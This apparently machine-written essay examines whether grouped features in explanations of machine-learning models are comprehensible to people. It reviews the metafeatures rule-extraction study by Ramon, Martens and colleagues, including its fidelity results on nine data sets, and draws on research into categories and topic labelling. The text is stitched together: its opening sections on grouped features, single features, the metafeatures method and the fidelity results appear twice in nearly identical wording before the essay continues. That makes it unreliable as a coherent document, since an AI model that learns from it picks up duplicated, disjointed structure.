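# Whether people understand grouped features in explanations of machine-learning models

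## Grouped features and the explanations built from them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn a set of inputs into a prediction. Each input is called a feature. A bank's model may use an applicant's age and income to predict whether she will repay a loan, and a spam filter uses the words of an email to predict whether it is junk. A model that predicts one of a few labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", is called a classifier.

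An explanation of a model describes, in terms meant for people, how its features lead to its predictions. Some explanations cover a single decision, such as the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States requires lenders to give when they reject an applicant. Global explanations describe the model's behaviour over all the cases it might be given. Someone who wants to know whether a model has learned a social bias, or a pattern that held only by accident in its training data, needs a global explanation.

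A global explanation can go through ten features one at a time, but many models have tens of thousands, such as every word in a collection of documents, every pixel in an image, or every page that somebody could have liked on Facebook. Features at this level of the raw data are called fine-grained features, and a common way to make explanations of them readable is to group them. A grouped feature, such as "horror films" or "left lung", is a set of fine-grained features that an explanation treats as one unit. Grouping helps only if the groups are comprehensible, meaning that readers can understand what each group stands for and use it correctly. Researchers often assume this when they build groups and leave testing it for later.

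Groups differ between fields. In image recognition, a group is often a superpixel, which is a patch of similar pixels. In text, it is often a topic, a set of words that tend to appear in the same documents. A concept is a property people already have a word for, such as "striped", that researchers try to locate inside an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is a direction inside a neural network that a second network has found, and researchers usually interpret it from the inputs that activate it most.

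### Why single features explain so little

In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published models that predict personal traits from the Facebook pages people had liked. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) uses those models to show what goes wrong when an explanation relies on single features. The data covered 55,814 pages. Each page was one feature, with the value 1 for users who had liked it and 0 for everyone else. The average user had liked 170 pages, so about 99.7% of the values were zeros, and the average page had likes from roughly three users in a thousand.

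Kosinski and colleagues explained their models by listing the pages most strongly associated with each trait. For high intelligence, the list included "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". Ramon and colleagues object that such features have low coverage, which is the number of cases in which a feature has a nonzero value. A model can label a user "highly intelligent" because of 170 other pages, even if the user has liked none of the listed ones. The list then doesn't explain that user's label. This problem is common because the data are so sparse that any given page is missing from most users' likes.

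Even a mathematically simple model can be hard to understand if it has many features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With 55,814 weights, it is transparent only in principle, although textbooks usually present linear models as the transparent alternative to neural networks. Ramon and colleagues therefore use the term "black box" for any model with a very large number of features, whereas earlier work on the same kind of explanation reserved it for strongly nonlinear models.

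Training the model on fewer features would avoid all this but, according to the study, would reduce predictive performance too much. Earlier experiments, including a benchmark by De Cnudde and colleagues on 41 sets of behavioural data, found that a great many of the features each contribute a little to the prediction, and that discarding or compressing them makes models perform worse. The model therefore keeps its thousands of features, which are grouped only in the explanation. A model trained on single pages has no input called "horror films", so somebody has to check whether an explanation that uses this group matches what the model does.

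The explanations in this study are explanation rules, a short set of if-then rules trained to reproduce the predictions of a complex model. To get them, one runs the finished model on all the cases, writes down its predictions, puts the true answers aside, and trains a small rule-based model on the predictions instead. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same prediction:

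fidelity = (cases where rules and model agree) ÷ (all cases)

If a model labels 1,000 users and the rules match the model's label for 800 of them, fidelity is 80%, regardless of how many of those labels are correct. Accuracy is a separate score that measures agreement with the truth. Good rules for an inaccurate model should reproduce its mistakes.

Rules about single features can reach high fidelity if there are enough of them. The study cites work on text by Sushil and colleagues (2018), whose rules came close to the underlying model but numbered in the hundreds, so they barely help a reader understand it. Shorter rule sets cover too few cases. The study also takes from Diederich (2008) a problem that affects rule sets of any length. A rule about single words shows each word outside its sentence, which makes it hard to interpret, and a single card payment or a single like is just as hard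 to interpret apart from everything else the person did.

### How the metafeatures method works

Ramon, Martens and Praet of the University of Antwerp, with Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD, call their grouped features metafeatures. They want a set of metafeatures to have four properties. It should be much smaller than the set of original features, which makes rules faster to compute and perhaps more stable. Each metafeature should be dense, with a value above zero for many more people than any single Facebook page. The set should be faithful to the original features by keeping the information that separates cases the model labels one way from cases it labels the other. And each metafeature should have semantic comprehensibility, an interpretation that a person can grasp, such as "Entrepreneurship" for a set of Facebook pages or "Concert halls" for a set of GPS locations. An early version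 of the preprint also listed mutual exclusivity, meaning that groups don't overlap. Later versions don't list it but build it into how the metafeatures are constructed.

Groups can come from experts, who sort the pages into categories by hand, or from the data. For the data-driven kind the study uses matrix factorisation. Write the data as a table X with one row for each of n people and one column for each of m pages. Factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

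X ≈ L × R

L has a row for each person and a column for each of the k groups. R has a row for each group and a column for each page, and its entries are weights that show how strongly each page is tied to each group. Pages that the same people tend to like get high weights in the same group, because this lets a few groups reproduce a big table with little error. The calculation uses no information about what the pages are about.

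The study uses two forms of factorisation, singular value decomposition (SVD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Only SVD allows negative weights, so NMF's groups are easier to relate to the data, because a negative quantity of likes has no obvious meaning. NMF also gave better fidelity overall, and the study reports mainly on it.

Three steps remain once R is available. The first assigns each page only to the group in which it has its largest weight, by setting that entry of R to 1 and the others in the column to 0. The second counts each person's likes in each group. The third divides these counts by the person's total number of likes. An invented example with six pages and two groups shows the arithmetic.

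| Page | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 2 | Goes to | Does the user like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Shining | 0.9 | 0.0 | group 1 | yes |
| Halloween | 0.8 | 0.1 | group 1 | no |
| The Social Network | 0.5 | 0.4 | group 1 | yes |
| Python | 0.0 | 0.9 | group 2 | yes |
| Stack Overflow | 0.0 | 0.8 | group 2 | no |
| GitHub | 0.1 | 0.7 | group 2 | no |

This user has two likes in group 1 and one in group 2. Dividing by three gives 0.67 and 0.33, and those two numbers replace the original row of six ones and zeros. *The Social Network*, a film about the founding of Facebook, has almost the same weight in both groups, but it is counted entirely in group 1. If its weights had been 0.4 and 0.5, the same three likes would have given the user scores of 0.33 and 0.67. The calculation also doesn't name the groups, so somebody has to read the list and decide that group 1 is "films" and group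 2 is "programming".

Ramon and colleagues included the assignment and the division largely to make the rules easier to understand. These steps replace a condition such as "the value of this metafeature is above 0.3", where 0.3 has no clear meaning, with one about the percentage of a person's likes. They also tried using the raw values from L, and the fidelity of the rules hardly changed.

If the number of groups, k, is set too low, the groups are very broad, and if it is set too high, many are near-duplicates. The authors tried values from 10 to 1,000 and kept the one that gave the rules the highest fidelity on validation data, without considering comprehensibility.

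A standard decision-tree algorithm called CART then learns the rules. It divides the cases by a threshold on one metafeature, choosing the division that best separates the model's two labels, and repeats this within each part. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is one if-then rule. For a model that predicts gender from the pages that people in Flanders like, one rule predicts "female" for users with less than 2% of their likes in "Female media", less than 6% in "Cooking" and more than 11% in "Interior Design". The corresponding rule built from single pages predicts "female" for users who like the magazine *Flair*, Lou Reed, and the duo Angus and Julia Stone.

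### Fidelity on nine data sets

The experiments used seven behavioural datasets and two text datasets. On each one, the authors trained a logistic regression, a linear model, with all the fine-grained features. They then extracted rules from the model twice, once using the single features and once using metafeatures, and measured fidelity on cases not used in training.

| Data set | The model predicts | Fine-grained features | Groups (k) | Fidelity, single features | Fidelity, metafeatures |
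|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 (films watched) | gender | 1,682 | 100 | 72.43% | 75.29% |
| Movielens1m (films watched) | gender | 3,883 | 10 | 75.53% | 78.92% |
| Airline (tweets) | sentiment | 5,183 | 700 | 90.53% | 90.79% |
| Facebook (likes) | gender | 5,357 | 70 | 75.08% | 81.73% |
| Yahoomovies (films watched) | gender | 11,915 | 100 | 77.32% | 80.41% |
| Tafeng (supermarket purchases) | age | 23,719 | 10 | 68.72% | 69.39% |
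| 20news (news posts) | topic | 41,356 | 70 | 96.38% | 96.11% |
| Libimseti (dating-site ratings) | gender | 166,353 | 10 | 77.18% | 94.52% |
| Flickr (pictures) | number of comments | 190,991 | 30 | 63.23% | 83.69% |

Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, with an average gain of 6.05 percentage points. The difference was significant at the 1% level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. The journal version, *Can metafeatures help improve explanations of prediction models* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021), repeated the comparison with random forests, which are nonlinear models made of many decision trees. Metafeatures then gave higher fidelity on all nine data sets, with an average gain of 5.84 points.

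Flickr and Libimseti account for about 70% of the total gain, so the average overstates the gain on a typical data set. The mean gain on the other seven data sets is 2.4 points, and the median over all nine is about 3.

On Flickr, rules built from single features fail almost completely. The researchers set the model's threshold so that it would label about as many pictures "popular" as the data contained, around 37%. A single rule that called every picture unpopular would therefore agree with the model about 63% of the time, and the rules from single features agreed 63.23% of the time. For this situation the study has a second score, f-fidelity, which measures how well the rules pick out the pictures that the model labels popular. It rose from 0.84% with single features to 78.09% with metafeatures, a large improvement and what one would expect if sparsity is the problem that groups solve.

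Libimseti is less persuasive evidence. A small tree built on single features predicted the users' true gender with 94.38% accuracy, compared with 82.71% for the black-box model. Ramon and colleagues remark that there is little reason to explain a black box after the fact on such a data set, because a simple model would have done better. The exception in the other direction, 20news, is also weak evidence. Only about 4% of the posts are labelled "atheism", so a rule that never predicted the label would be about 96% accurate.

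I take the gain in fidelity to be genuine but, on most of these data sets, modest.

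## Grouped features and the explanations built from them

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn a set of inputs, called features, into a prediction. A bank's model may use an applicant's age and income to predict whether she will repay a loan, and a spam filter uses the words of an email to predict whether it is junk. A model that chooses between a few labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", is called a classifier.

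An explanation of a model is meant to show people how the features lead to the predictions. Some explanations cover a single decision, such as the reasons that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders in the United States to give when they reject an applicant. Others are global and describe the model's behaviour over all the cases it might be given. Someone who wants to know whether a model has picked up a social bias, or a pattern that held only by accident in its training data, needs a global explanation.

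A global explanation can describe ten features one at a time, but many models have tens of thousands, for example one for each word in a collection of documents, each pixel in an image, or each page that somebody could have liked on Facebook. Features at this level of the raw data are called fine-grained features, and a common way to make an explanation of them readable is to group them. A grouped feature, such as "horror films" or "left lung", is a set of fine-grained features that an explanation treats as one unit. Grouping helps only if the group is comprehensible, meaning that the person reading the explanation can grasp what the group stands for and use it correctly. Researchers often assume this when they build groups and leave testing it for later.

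Groups differ from field to field. In image recognition, a group is often a superpixel, a region of similar pixels. In text, it is often a topic, a set of words that tend to appear in the same documents. A concept is a property people already have a word for, such as "striped", that researchers try to locate inside an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is a direction inside a neural network that a second network has found, and researchers usually interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

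### Why single features explain so little

In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published models that predict personal traits from the Facebook pages people had liked. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) uses those models to show what goes wrong when an explanation relies on single features. The data covered 55,814 pages, and each page was one feature, with the value 1 for users who had liked it and 0 for everyone else. The average user had liked 170 pages, so the average page had likes from about three users in a thousand.

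Kosinski and colleagues explained their models by listing the pages most strongly associated with each trait. For high intelligence, the list included "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". Ramon and colleagues object to the low coverage of such lists, where coverage is the number of cases in which a feature has a value other than zero. A user who has liked none of the listed pages can still get the label "highly intelligent" because of 170 other pages, and the list does not explain that user's label.

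Even a mathematically simple model can be hard to understand if it has many features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and people often describe it as the transparent alternative to a neural network. A linear model with 55,814 weights is transparent in principle, but it has too many weights for a person to follow in practice. Ramon and colleagues therefore use the term "black box" for any model with a very large number of features, whereas earlier work on the same kind of explanation reserved it for strongly nonlinear models.

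Training the model on fewer features could avoid all this, but the authors argue that it would hurt performance too much. Earlier experiments, including a benchmark by De Cnudde and colleagues on 41 sets of behavioural data, found that a great many features contribute to the prediction, and that models perform worse when someone discards or compresses them. So the model keeps its thousands of features, and the grouping happens only in the explanation. A model that learned from single pages has no input called "horror films", so somebody has to check whether an explanation that uses this group matches what the model does.

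The explanations in this study are explanation rules, a short set of if-then rules that reproduce, as far as they can, the predictions of a complex model. To get them, one runs the finished model on all the cases, writes down its predictions, puts the true answers aside, and trains a small rule-based model on the predictions instead. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same prediction:

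fidelity = (cases where rules and model agree) ÷ (all cases)

If a model labels 1,000 users and the rules match the model's label for 800 of them, fidelity is 80%, regardless of how many of those labels are correct. Agreement with the truth is measured separately, as accuracy. Good rules for a bad model should therefore reproduce its mistakes.

Rules about single features can reach high fidelity if there are enough of them. Sushil and colleagues, whose 2018 work on text the study cites, came close to the underlying model but needed hundreds of rules, which leaves a reader understanding the model little better than before. Shorter rule sets cover too few cases. Rules about single words, however few, also show each word outside its sentence, a problem the study takes from Diederich (2008). A single card payment or like is just as hard to interpret apart from everything else the person did.

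### How the metafeatures method works

Ramon, Martens and Praet of the University of Antwerp, with Evgeniou of the business school INSEAD, call their grouped features metafeatures and set four criteria for them. There should be far fewer metafeatures than original features, so that rules take less computation and are perhaps more stable. Each metafeature should be dense, meaning that its value is above zero for many more people than the value of any single original feature. The set should be faithful to the original features, meaning that it keeps the information that separates cases the model labels one way from those it labels the other. Each metafeature should also have semantic comprehensibility, meaning that a person can understand what it represents. For example, "Entrepreneurship" might cover a set of Facebook pages, and "Concert halls" a set of GPS locations. An early version of the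 preprint also listed mutual exclusivity, meaning that groups don't overlap. Later versions build this into how the groups are constructed instead of listing it.

Groups can come from experts, who sort the pages into categories by hand, or from the data. For the data-driven kind the study uses matrix factorisation. Write the data as a table X with one row for each of n people and one column for each of m pages. Factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

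X ≈ L × R

Here L has a row for each person and a column for each of the k groups. R has a row for each group and a column for each page, and its entries are weights that measure how strongly each page is tied to each group. Pages that the same people tend to like get high weights in the same group, because this lets a few groups reproduce a big table with little error. The calculation uses no information about what the pages are about.

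The authors tried two forms of factorisation: singular value decomposition (SVD), which allows negative weights, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which doesn't. NMF's groups are easier to relate to the data, because a negative quantity of likes has no obvious meaning. NMF also gave better fidelity overall, and the authors report mainly on it.

Once R is available, each page goes entirely to the group in which it has its largest weight, so that entry of R becomes 1 and the others in the column become 0. Each person's value for a group is then the number of their likes that fall in that group, divided by their total number of likes. An invented example with six pages and two groups shows the arithmetic.

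| Page | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 2 | Goes to | Does the user like it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Shining | 0.9 | 0.0 | group 1 | yes |
| Halloween | 0.8 | 0.1 | group 1 | no |
| The Social Network | 0.5 | 0.4 | group 1 | yes |
| Python | 0.0 | 0.9 | group 2 | yes |
| Stack Overflow | 0.0 | 0.8 | group 2 | no |
| GitHub | 0.1 | 0.7 | group 2 | no |

This user has two likes in group 1 and one in group 2. Dividing each count by three gives 0.67 and 0.33, and these two numbers replace the original row of six ones and zeros. *The Social Network*, a film about the founding of Facebook, has almost the same weight in both groups but is assigned entirely to group 1. If its weights had been 0.4 and 0.5, this user would have scored 0.33 and 0.67 with the same likes. The calculation also does not name the groups, so someone has to read the list and decide that group 1 is "films" and group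 2 is "programming".

Ramon and colleagues included the assignment and the division largely to make the rules easier to understand. These steps let a rule's condition refer to a percentage of a person's likes, instead of being something like "the value of this metafeature is above 0.3", where 0.3 has no clear meaning. The researchers also tried the raw values from L, and the fidelity of the rules hardly changed.

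Setting the number of groups, k, too low makes the groups very broad, and setting it too high makes many of them near-duplicates. The authors tried values from 10 to 1,000 and, without considering comprehensibility, kept the one that gave the rules the highest fidelity on separate validation data.

A standard decision-tree algorithm called CART then learns the rules. It splits the cases at the threshold on one metafeature that best separates the model's two labels, then repeats this within each part. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is an if-then rule. For a model that predicts gender from the pages that people in Flanders like, one rule predicts "female" for users with less than 2% of their likes in "Female media", less than 6% in "Cooking" and more than 11% in "Interior Design". A rule built from single pages instead of groups predicts "female" for users who like the magazine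 *Flair*, Lou Reed, and the duo Angus and Julia Stone.

### Fidelity on nine data sets

The experiments used seven sets of behavioural data and two of text. For each, the authors trained a logistic regression, a linear model, on all the fine-grained features. They then extracted rules from it twice, once with the individual features and once with metafeatures, and measured fidelity on cases not used in training.

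| Data set | The model predicts | Fine-grained features | Groups (k) | Fidelity, single features | Fidelity, metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 (films watched) | gender | 1,682 | 100 | 72.43% | 75.29% |
| Movielens1m (films watched) | gender | 3,883 | 10 | 75.53% | 78.92% |
| Airline (tweets) | sentiment | 5,183 | 700 | 90.53% | 90.79% |
| Facebook (likes) | gender | 5,357 | 70 | 75.08% | 81.73% |
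| Yahoomovies (films watched) | gender | 11,915 | 100 | 77.32% | 80.41% |
| Tafeng (supermarket purchases) | age | 23,719 | 10 | 68.72% | 69.39% |
| 20news (news posts) | topic | 41,356 | 70 | 96.38% | 96.11% |
| Libimseti (dating-site ratings) | gender | 166,353 | 10 | 77.18% | 94.52% |
| Flickr (pictures) | popularity | 190,991 | 30 | 63.23% | 83.69% |

Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, with an average gain of 6.05 percentage points. The difference is significant at the 1% level by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. The journal version, *Can metafeatures help improve explanations of prediction models* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021), repeats the comparison with random forests, which are nonlinear models made of many decision trees. Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on all nine data sets there, with an average gain of 5.84 points.

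However, Flickr and Libimseti account for about 70% of the total gain, so the average overstates the gain on a typical data set. The mean gain on the other seven data sets is 2.4 points, and the median over all nine is about 3.

On Flickr, rules built from single features fail almost completely. The model's threshold was set so that it would label about 37% of pictures "popular", roughly the share in the data. The single-feature rules agreed with the model 63.23% of the time, about the same as a rule that called every picture unpopular. The study has a second score for this situation, f-fidelity, which measures how well the rules pick out the cases the model labels positive. On Flickr it rose from 0.84% with single features to 78.09% with metafeatures. One would expect such a large improvement if sparsity is the problem that groups solve.

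The result on Libimseti is less persuasive. A small tree of single features predicted the users' true gender with 94.38% accuracy, compared with 82.71% for the black-box model. Ramon and colleagues remark that such a data set hardly calls for explaining a black box after the fact, because a simple model would have predicted better. The one loss, on 20news, also carries little weight, because only about 4% of the posts there have the label "atheism", and a rule that never used the label would already be about 96% accurate. The gain in fidelity looks genuine overall, though modest for most of these data sets.

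### Expert-made groups against data-driven ones

For two of the data sets, the authors also had handmade categories: 50 for the Facebook pages and 18 for the films in Movielens1m. The last column below, calculated from the share of each label in the data, gives the approximate fidelity of a single rule that assigns everyone the more common gender.

| Data set | Single features | Data-driven groups | Expert-made groups | Same label for everybody |
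|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 75.08% | 81.73% | 77.66% | about 68% |
| Movielens1m | 75.53% | 78.92% | 71.47% | about 72% |

The study treats the hand-made categories as comprehensible by design, but on both datasets they produced less faithful rules than the groups from the factorisation. They still did better than single pages on Facebook, but on Movielens1m they did worse than single films and about as well as no explanation. The pattern was the same with random forests, where the hand-made categories did better than single pages on Facebook (78.91% against 77.29%) and worse than single films on Movielens1m (72.35% against 78.05%).

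Two data sets are too few to show that groups must give up fidelity to make sense to people. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the authors could tune the number of data-driven groups for fidelity, while the expert categories were fixed. The number of groups alone doesn't explain the gap, since on Movielens1m ten data-driven groups had higher fidelity than 18 expert ones. A more likely reason, which the study doesn't test, is that factorisation groups films that share an audience. If men and women tend to watch different films, such groups will track gender, whereas a hand-made category can mix films with different audiences. Expert categories might do better when the model predicts something else. The authors advise that expert categories may still be preferable where a plain meaning is essential, provided they improve on single features, as they did on Facebook.

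Another advantage of expert categories is that they stay the same when a model is retrained. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random resamples of the training data, extracted rules from each, and measured the overlap between the features in each pair of rule sets (the number of shared features divided by the number that occur in either). They recomputed the data-driven groups each time, and counted two groups as the same only if their top-20 lists overlapped by more than half on the same measure, which requires at least 14 shared entries. On Facebook the average overlap was 50.44% with expert categories and 18.81% with data-driven groups. A user who has learned what the data-driven groups in one explanation mean may therefore find most of them gone after the model is retrained. With only ten groups, as on Movielens1m, the data-driven ones were more stable, at 75.18% against 46.01%. Metafeatures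 were more stable than single features on five of the nine data sets (an early version of the preprint reported eight), but the difference isn't significant.

### The assumption that people can read the groups

A computer can produce all of these scores without anyone reading a rule. Ramon and colleagues call comprehensibility "subjective in nature" and say it depends on the application and on what users expect. They didn't measure it, since that "would require experimentation with people", and they assume that the groups from the factorisation are meaningful. Testing fidelity first makes some sense, because if the groups hadn't improved it, there would have been little reason to recruit people to read them. The journal version has no test with users either, and mentions users' perceptions as a subject for future research.

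The authors do control length. They use the number of rules as a proxy score, a computed number that takes the place of people's judgement. They allow at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each, the most that a tree five levels deep can hold. In support, they cite research on how people decide, such as the argument by Hauser and colleagues that consumers' decision rules should be few, with few conditions in each, because people economise on mental effort. They note that researchers generally assume fewer rules are easier to understand. This assumption isn't unreasonable, since few people would want to read 3,000 rules.

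But the limit was the same for rules with single features and rules with metafeatures, so it can't show that one kind is easier to understand than the other. "Lou Reed" and "Interior Design" each count as one condition. A full tree of five levels also has 31 splits, and each could involve a different group, so a reader might have to learn 31 groups to follow every rule.

The usual practice, which the authors follow, is to look at the features with the highest weights in a group and think of a name that fits. For each group in its examples, the journal version prints the top 20 features and the name the authors chose. The "Cooking" group contains *Dagelijkse kost*, a Flemish cooking programme, and a few other pages about food, but also a zoo, a jobs site, two publishers, a radio station and the audio brand Bose. "Tech companies" includes BMW, Audi and Volvo. In the film data, "Drama" includes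 *Muppet Treasure Island*, *Dracula: Dead and Loving It* and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. A rule from that data predicts "female" for people who watched enough films with female leads and at least 3% "drama movies". A reader who took "drama" in its ordinary sense would count the wrong films when applying the rule.

Four pages appear twice in the lists, although the construction puts every page in exactly one group. IKEA, for example, is under both "Cooking" and "Interior Design", and the web shop bol.com is under both "Cooking" and "Tech companies". Apparently the lists rank pages by their weights before the assignment step. If so, some of the pages used to name a group don't count towards that group when the rules are applied.

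None of this proves that people would misunderstand the rules. The article says that naming groups may take knowledge of the field, and that its main aim was to demonstrate how this is usually done. Still, the names came from people who knew the method and the data, and no independent reader checked them. The article shows no groups for the other six data sets because, it says, the meaning of their features isn't public. Grouping can improve fidelity even when nobody knows what the features mean. Libimseti had one of the largest gains in the study, although nobody has named its ten groups.

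The best case for the groups comes from the news posts, where the model had to recognise posts about atheism. About 7% of the posts on that topic came from one man, Bob Beauchaine, who ended them with a quotation about Queens, the Bronx and Manhattan. The model had learned to treat his name and signature as signs of atheism, which doesn't help it classify posts by anyone else. This was hard to notice in rules that used single words such as "atheism", "atheists" and "morality". One of the metafeatures revealed it, because its top words included "Beauchaine", "Queens", "Bronx", "sank" and "Manhattan". Those words don't belong to any ordinary category, and only someone who had gone back to the posts could have given the group its name in the article, "Posts from Bob Beauchaine".

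## What makes a group of features meaningful to a person

Ramon and colleagues assume that the groups they get from matrix factorisation are "semantically meaningful". This phrase can mean at least four things: that the members of a group seem to belong together (belonging), that somebody can name the group (naming), that different people give it similar names (agreement), and that the name lets a person decide correctly whether a new item is in the group (sorting).

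To use an explanation rule, readers mostly need to be able to sort features into groups. For example, to apply a rule about people with more than 11% of their likes in "Interior Design", a reader has to judge which pages count as interior design. The people who build the groups usually stop at naming them. Much the same was true of topics in text when Chang and colleagues (2009) observed, in *Reading Tea Leaves*, that practitioners typically assumed their topics were meaningful, although there had been no quantitative test of whether they were.

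### Meeting one condition and failing another

Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, ran two topic models on tweets about Australian politics and asked four people who knew the subject to name the resulting lists of ten words. The experts couldn't name the list "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", even though half of its words are colours and a couple concern clothing. The list also ranked ninth out of 60 on a score of how often its words occur together in Wikipedia.

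People can have a concept without knowing a name for it. In *Categorization and Concepts*, Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho give the example of the small plastic tubes at the ends of shoelaces, which people recognise and can think about without knowing that they are called aglets. But a group of features in an explanation needs a name, because otherwise the reader has to keep the whole list in mind.

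People can also each find a name for a set of items without agreeing on what the items have in common. If twelve people name a set and their names refer to six different categories, all twelve have "interpreted" it, but a thirteenth person who sees only one of the names learns little about the set. Something like this happened in an experiment by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, described later.

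Even a name that everybody would choose can be wrong. In the Twitter study, the list "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation" was labelled "Gun control". Two experts then read the 30 tweets most representative of that topic and labelled them "Foreign Interference Act". A reader who used the "Gun control" label to decide which new tweets belonged to the topic would pick the wrong ones.

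### Easy to label, with high agreement

Doogan and Buntine drew five propositions from earlier work on topic models and tested them. Two concern the word lists. The first is that people can easily label an interpretable topic, and the second is that they largely agree on its label. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) connects both propositions to its account of coherence as a reader's sense that a set of terms, seen together, points to an identifiable category.

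Together, the two propositions make a usable definition, because researchers can collect labels and count how many match. Doogan and Buntine had their experts write labels. Earlier studies had often asked people only whether they thought they could label a topic, and untrained people are poor judges of their own performance. In the runs with 60 topics, the experts' percentage agreement was between 37% and 50%, depending on the model and how the tweets were prepared. A chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement, gave 0.45 to 0.58. Doogan and Buntine call this moderate to strong for a task in which people can write whatever they like, which seems fair. Still, an explanation usually shows one label per group, and on these figures another expert would often have written a different one.

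Topics that more of the experts could label also tended to get more agreement. Rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 in the same runs, so the two conditions are related but not interchangeable.

Doogan and Buntine doubt that agreement between people who label topics independently is the right standard. Researchers who use topic models tend to discuss a topic and settle on one label, so independent labels may differ even for a topic that the team would come to understand well. People can also agree because they made the same mistake, as might have happened with "Gun control". Doogan and Buntine's remaining propositions about interpretability therefore concern the documents behind a topic, which should be easy to label and should match the word list. For a group of Facebook pages, the equivalent is to check the group's name against all of its pages and against the people who score highly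 on the group.

### Correlated properties and the basic level

*Basic objects in natural categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) gives an influential explanation of why people see some sets as categories. Properties in the world come in clusters. For example, an animal with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills. Categories such as "bird" follow these clusters, so their members share many properties with each other and few with non-members.

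The same work explains why people prefer some categories to others. An object can be furniture, a chair and an office chair, but people normally call it a chair. Rosch and colleagues call this middle level of category the basic level. Their participants could list few properties that all furniture has in common, many that chairs have in common, and only slightly more that a particular kind of chair has. "Chair" therefore gives a listener a lot of information about the object and still distinguishes it from tables and beds.

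Factorisation also finds clusters of things that go together, but the correlations are of a different kind. Rosch's clusters consist of properties that occur in the same objects, whereas the pages in a factorised group are liked by the same people. If fans of horror films also tend to like a certain energy drink, the calculation puts the drink in the group with the films. Factorised groups satisfy belonging when pages that share an audience also share content, which is probably common for films of one genre and less common for pages in general.

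The calculation also does nothing to keep groups at the basic level. Their breadth depends on how many there are, and the ten groups for Movielens1m hold nearly 400 films each on average. Some groups of that size may fit an everyday word, but others will fall between two levels because they are too mixed to call "horror" and too narrow to call "films". A person who has to name such a group will pick the nearest familiar word.

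### Theories that hold a category together

In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985), Murphy and Medin argue that similarity alone can't explain why the members of a category belong together. Any two things are similar in countless ways. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both take up space and weigh less than 10,000 kilograms. Murphy and Medin think that which properties count depends on people's background theories, meaning their rough understanding of how things work and what causes what.

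One of their examples is a man who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Observers may well conclude that he is drunk, although few people would list this as a property of drunk people. He fits the category because drunkenness would explain what he did.

On the older view, people learn a typical example of each category from experience, which is close to what matrix factorisation does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes that kind of learning as a simple process of statistical association with little room for active revision. If Murphy and Medin are right, an algorithm like matrix factorisation can find that certain features go together, but the reader has to supply the reason. Sometimes the reader needs only one fact. For example, the words from Bob Beauchaine's signature make sense as a group only to somebody who knows about his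 posts.

Readers may come up with a reason why features belong together, whether or not it is the right one. Suppose a group from supermarket data contains nappies, ready meals and coffee. A reader might name it "new parents", because tired people with a baby would buy all three. That name is a theory about the customers, and it can be tested. If it is right, baby wipes should be in the group too. If they are in another group, the name is doubtful, even though it fits the first three products well.

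One objection to Murphy and Medin is that they use "coherence" to cover several questions, including what makes a concept useful and what makes it refer to the right things. The term "semantically meaningful" has a similar problem, because a background theory can make the members of a group seem to belong together even if people can't use the group's name to sort features accurately.

### Categories that need a goal

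Some categories make no sense until people know what they are for. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied sets such as "things that could fall on your head" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". These ad hoc categories cut across the clusters of correlated properties that Rosch described, and most people rarely think of them.

In one experiment, 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that covered each set. One set was moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half of the students first read a short story that supplied a goal without naming the category. For this set, the story was about a man in Las Vegas who has double-crossed the Mafia. The other students saw only the items. For comparison, the experiment included sets from common categories (fruit, birds and sports). It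 also included sets that Barsalou had put together to form no category, such as "blue, erase, riddle, monkey", which came with unrelated stories. Judges then sorted the students' labels by meaning. The agreement score is 1 if all the labels for a set refer to the same category.

| Kind of set | Labels given, items only | Labels given, with story | Agreement, items only | Agreement, with story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
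| Common categories | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Ad hoc categories | 83% | 97% | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| No category | 31% | 14% | not scored | not scored |

For ad hoc categories, a score of 0.59 corresponds to almost six different categories among twelve labels, and 0.90 to slightly more than two. The story thus greatly improved agreement but only slightly improved naming, which was already at 83%. It also made the labels easier to find, with an average rating of 6.33 out of 7 with the story and 4.29 without it. The small drop for common categories came from students who wrote phrases like "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit".

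The last row shows a risk of naming groups by looking at them. Students were told that some sets formed no category and that they should write a zero for those. Without a story, they still named meaningless sets in almost a third of cases. An analyst who has to name every group in an explanation is under more pressure to find a name than those students were.

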